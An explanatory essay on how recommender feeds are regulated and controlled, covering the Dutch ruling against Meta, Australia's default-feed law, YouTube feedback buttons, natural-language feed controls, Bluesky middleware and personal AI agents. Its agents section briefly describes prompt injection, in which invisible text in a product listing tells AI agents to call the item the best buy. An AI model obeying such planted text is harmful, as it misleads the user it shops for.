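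Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October. Fabbri concludes from these two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. Lawyers often make inconsistent arguments, so this is weak evidence of intent. But the estimate was clearly too long for most users, who got the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until as late as mid-March. By the time of the appeal, Meta was contesting only procedural points. The appeal court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty for breaching it to €10 million.

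The order covers only the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that the European Commission had not issued its own interpretation of Article 27's rule on access. He examined the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and found that the companies tended to do the minimum needed to comply. Facebook's page on how it ranks notifications left the main parameters blank until March 2025.

### Australia's choice of default feed

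Australia has gone further by regulating what people see when they open an app. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. In *My feed, My Way*, a government announcement that September, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from social media.

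The feed choice is a small part of the Act. Online services, including games and AI chatbots, must look for foreseeable risks of serious harm and reduce them. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they must assess these risks in writing every year. Low-risk services, such as a café's website, are exempt.

The governing Labor Party has no majority in the Senate, so it needed votes from the Greens, who had introduced their own bill in April to make algorithmic feeds opt-in. In exchange, the Greens won higher penalties and a right for Australians to sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The Senate passed Labor's bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives passed it by 97 to 43.

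A court can now fine a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) calculates that 5% is the larger amount once turnover passes A$2.184 billion. For Meta, 5% would be more than US$10 billion. In the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty begins 12 months after royal assent. The minister confirmed a 12-month transition after the vote, which puts the start in late 2027.

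Much about the feed choice still depends on rules the minister will write. She can decide which services must offer it and how the controls work, and her department was consulting on those rules when the Act passed. GeekRadar points out that choosing a following feed determines which accounts supply the posts, but not how the service orders them. An operator could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, unless the rules forbid it.

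Before the vote, the US embassy warned against "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems", and the US ambassador said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The free-speech objection is stronger against the broad duty to prevent harm than against the feed choice, because the feed choice applies regardless of what posts say and lets users keep their current feed.

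### The case for opt-in

The campaign group Teach Us Consent wanted personalised recommendations to stay off until a user asks for them. More than 15,000 Australians pledged support for its campaign, which has since moved to Britain. The group's founder, Chanel Contos, told Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) that the aim was to bring autonomy "back into the hands of individuals". The group's British poll found that 90% of adults worry about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health, but this doesn't show that they want a different feed for themselves.

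In the Gauthier experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on users' opinions, probably because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. If that explanation is right, the choice of whether to use the algorithm matters more when someone opens an account than it does five years later.

Rintoul's *Social media laws* reports that communications minister Anika Wells ruled out an opt-in default and promised a pop-up box with a clear choice. The government calls this a "neutral choice", according to Secomb's *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned*. Teach Us Consent considers this consistent with its own approach. That seems generous, because a user who ignores the message under a true opt-in gets posts from the accounts she follows, while under a neutral choice what she gets depends on the minister's rules. If the app lets her dismiss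 the box and keep her current feed, personalised ranking remains the default in practice.

Research in other fields suggests that this detail could matter a great deal. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, with wide variation between studies. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied an American company that made new employees say yes or no to a retirement savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. Many people who stay with a default evidently have no strong wish for it.

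Apple's privacy prompt is a closer parallel. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people have refused. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. But Apple worded the buttons, and most of the apps belonged to other companies. If Australia lets each platform word its own message, a platform could label the buttons "Keep my personalised experience" and "Limit my feed", and the result would probably be different.

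About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X had already left the default feed before the experiment began, which complicates the usual claim that hardly anyone changes a setting. They were regular users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users may be lower. X also puts the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen, where switching takes one tap. Far fewer people would presumably have found the choice if it had been three menus deep.

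### What an off switch leaves alone

Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, support the duty of care but criticize how the government promoted it. They argue that a chronological feed still has rules about what to include and in what order, and that platforms still need algorithms to catch spam and place advertisements. They mainly object that choosing between two feeds designed by the platform gives people little influence over what the recommender system is optimized for. A user who wants some recommendations, but not ones chosen to keep her watching, has to accept all recommendations or none.

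Proposed improvements include feeds that put a user's favourite accounts first or let her change the ranking's objectives directly. YouTube's work with outside experts, cited as another example, led it to spread out videos that could harm teenagers when watched in large numbers, such as make-up clips. An option to turn the algorithm off does nothing to encourage such improvements for people who leave it on. Australia's social media ban for under-16s has also cut younger teenagers off from these improvements.

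An expert quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* says that leaving the personalised feed doesn't stop a company from profiling people. The expert would make the safer setting the default and limit the goals companies can set for their recommendation systems. But which setting is safer depends on the harm. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook, the chronological feed was more civil but contained more content from untrustworthy sources.

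Switching off recommendations does not give users control over who is shown their own posts. A researcher commenting in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* notes that the draft law did not account for how recommender systems promote what users, including children, upload. A 16-year-old could switch off her own recommendations and still have no say over which strangers the platform shows her videos to.

### Buttons that say "not interested"

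Most services let people adjust the ranking as well as opt out of it. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and found nine common types of control. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, he describes these controls as quite limited and says little is known about how they alter feeds.

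YouTube is an exception, because two independent teams have tested its buttons. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation (2022) report one test in *Does This Button Work?* More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Behind the button, the extension sent YouTube a different signal for each group of volunteers, and for a control group it sent nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones:

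| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a much better result for the "not interested" button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their simulated accounts watched many videos on one subject, and then each repeated a single method to try to get rid of it. Pressing "not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the subject's recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

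The two studies measured different things, and their accounts also behaved differently. A simulated account presses the button repeatedly and never contradicts it, whereas a person presses it once and then watches the next such video to the end. The Mozilla figures are therefore a better guide to what people experience, while the simulation shows what the button can do for someone unusually consistent. Liu and colleagues also found that 44% of the 300 American adult YouTube users they surveyed had never noticed the button.

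### Requests in the user's own words

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. Recommendations can change within the same session. On Threads, people can address the algorithm in a public post, and Instagram offers topic controls across its main feed, Reels and Explore. Typing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier than searching menus for equivalent settings, which may not exist.

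Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, asks what happens when a user's request conflicts with their behaviour. His example is someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Meta says it combines written instructions with its existing signals, so a request to stop is one of many inputs. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a topic entirely.

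In *CTRL-Rec: Controlling Recommender Systems With Natural Language*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe a research system that lets users influence their recommendations by typing requests. Asking a language model to judge every candidate post against every user's request would be far too slow and expensive, so they have it judge a large number of requests and items in advance, estimating whether a person who made that request would approve of that item. They then train two smaller models to imitate those judgments. One turns a request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for an item, much as the two-tower design does for users and posts. When somebody types a new request, the system has to process the text only once and can then compare it quickly with every item.

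The predicted approval becomes another term in the weighted sum:

score = usual score + (weight of the request × predicted approval)

In the earlier example, the parking complaint beat the soup recipe by 0.53 to 0.26 once a reply was worth ten likes. Suppose the reader now writes "more cooking, fewer local rows", and the system predicts approval of 0.9 for the recipe and 0.1 for the complaint:

| Weight of the request | Recipe | Parking complaint |
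|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.63 |

The recipe ranks first once the weight passes about 0.34. Below that, the complaint stays on top even though the system has interpreted her request correctly. Even at a weight of 1, the complaint returns to first place if she keeps answering complaints and her predicted chance of replying doubles to 0.12, which raises the complaint's score to 1.23. The operator sets the weight, so it also decides how much replying to complaints it takes to override her request.

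Carroll and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and found that it could steer recommendations in response to a wide range of requests. They also tested it with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, who reported more control and greater satisfaction than with conventional controls. These results are encouraging for films, which have well-documented plots and styles. But such a small study of film choices can't show how well the method would work on a political feed, where a language model must judge whether a post is "respectful", or whether users would still be satisfied after six months.

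Trattner argues that services should treat some requests as commands, so that if a user pauses a subject for a month, the pause lasts a month unless she deliberately ends it. In the example, a filter for parking complaints would remove them however often she had replied to them. He would let softer requests, such as "show less", adapt to behaviour, as long as the service discloses this. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend feedback with lasting effects and a full, permanent reset of the feed. A crude filter, however, might also hide the notice that the user's own street is about to lose its parking.

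### Choosing someone else's ranking

All these controls adjust a ranking whose basic goal the operator has chosen. Middleware is third-party ranking software that a user can choose instead of the operator's. Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel proposed it in *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021) as a way to weaken the political power of large platforms without breaking them up. For example, one user might choose a newspaper's ranker, and another might choose a church's.

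The social network Bluesky has offered something close to this since 2023. Angus and colleagues mention its "marketplace of feeds", in which users can design and share feeds. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the feed maker's server, which returns only the posts' identifiers, in order. Bluesky then fetches the text and pictures, removes anything its own moderators have taken down, and displays the rest. A feed's maker can therefore use any formula, from "every post containing the word *heron*" to a trained model, but can't bring back a post that Bluesky has taken down.

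*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) counted about 40,000 custom feeds. That is a lot of choice for a network of Bluesky's size, but the count doesn't show how many people read them. The paper also found that a single free service, SkyFeed, hosted most of the feeds, so many feed creators depended on one host even though users no longer depended on one company's ranking. New users start with feeds that Bluesky supplies, so defaults still have an effect despite the thousands of alternatives.

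Daphne Keller, a legal scholar who broadly favours middleware, set out the obstacles in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). One is cost. Somebody must pay for the servers, and a provider funded by advertising would have the same reason as Meta to keep people scrolling. Moderation costs even more. Even the largest platforms have few moderators for small languages, and a small provider that wanted its own rules on harassment could hardly hire a moderator for every language. Providers could share this work or buy it from the platform, but their feeds would then differ less than middleware is meant to allow.

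Privacy is a harder problem. Posts, likes and follows on Bluesky are public, so anyone making a feed can read them without special access. On Facebook, a useful ranker would have to read posts that a user's friends had shared with a limited audience. The user can consent for herself but can't really consent for her friends. Facebook had this problem in the Cambridge Analytica affair, when an outside app collected data on millions of people whose friends had installed it. Keller saw no easy solution. Middleware is therefore most practical on networks where everything is public, but most people talk to their friends on other networks.

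### Agents that choose for the user

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Seth Lazar, Luke Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue that a personal AI agent, rather than the platform, should choose what a user sees. The user would tell the agent what she values, and it would find and arrange suitable material. Because she can explain her aims in words, they argue, the agent would have less need for a record of everything she has watched, and it could serve those aims instead of guessing from her clicks.

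Browser extensions can already do part of this. The ones that Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues used re-ordered feeds according to the researchers' instructions, and the same technique could apply a user's instructions instead. In the earlier desk lamp example, a shopping agent could read all three listings and pick lamp A regardless of how the site ranked them.

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that finding candidates among billions of posts is expensive without the platform's own index. An agent can also follow instructions that a seller or propagandist hides in a page (prompt injection). For example, a listing for a lamp might contain invisible text telling AI agents to describe it as the best buy.

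The greater worry is who supplies the agent. In *Resist Platform-Controlled AI Agents and Champion User-Centric Agent Advocates* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Lazar himself warn that big platforms' agents could increase surveillance and lock users in more tightly than feeds do. In Franck and Peitz's terms, an agent that most people used would have recommendation power, since it would choose what they see and businesses would need it to reach them. If its maker took commission on lamps, the seller's payment would be back in the formula, but a different company would collect it. The shopper might be even less likely to notice, because an agent that returns one lamp gives her no list to compare it with.

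Kapoor and colleagues want agents that answer to the user, and they call for public access to computing power, common technical standards and rules that stop platforms from shutting out independent agents. Whether platforms may shut agents out is already in dispute. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary customer, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements. Both claims can be true. A shop has a fair interest in knowing whether software is using a customer's account, but if it may refuse any agent it recognises, customers will be able to use only agents that suit the shop.
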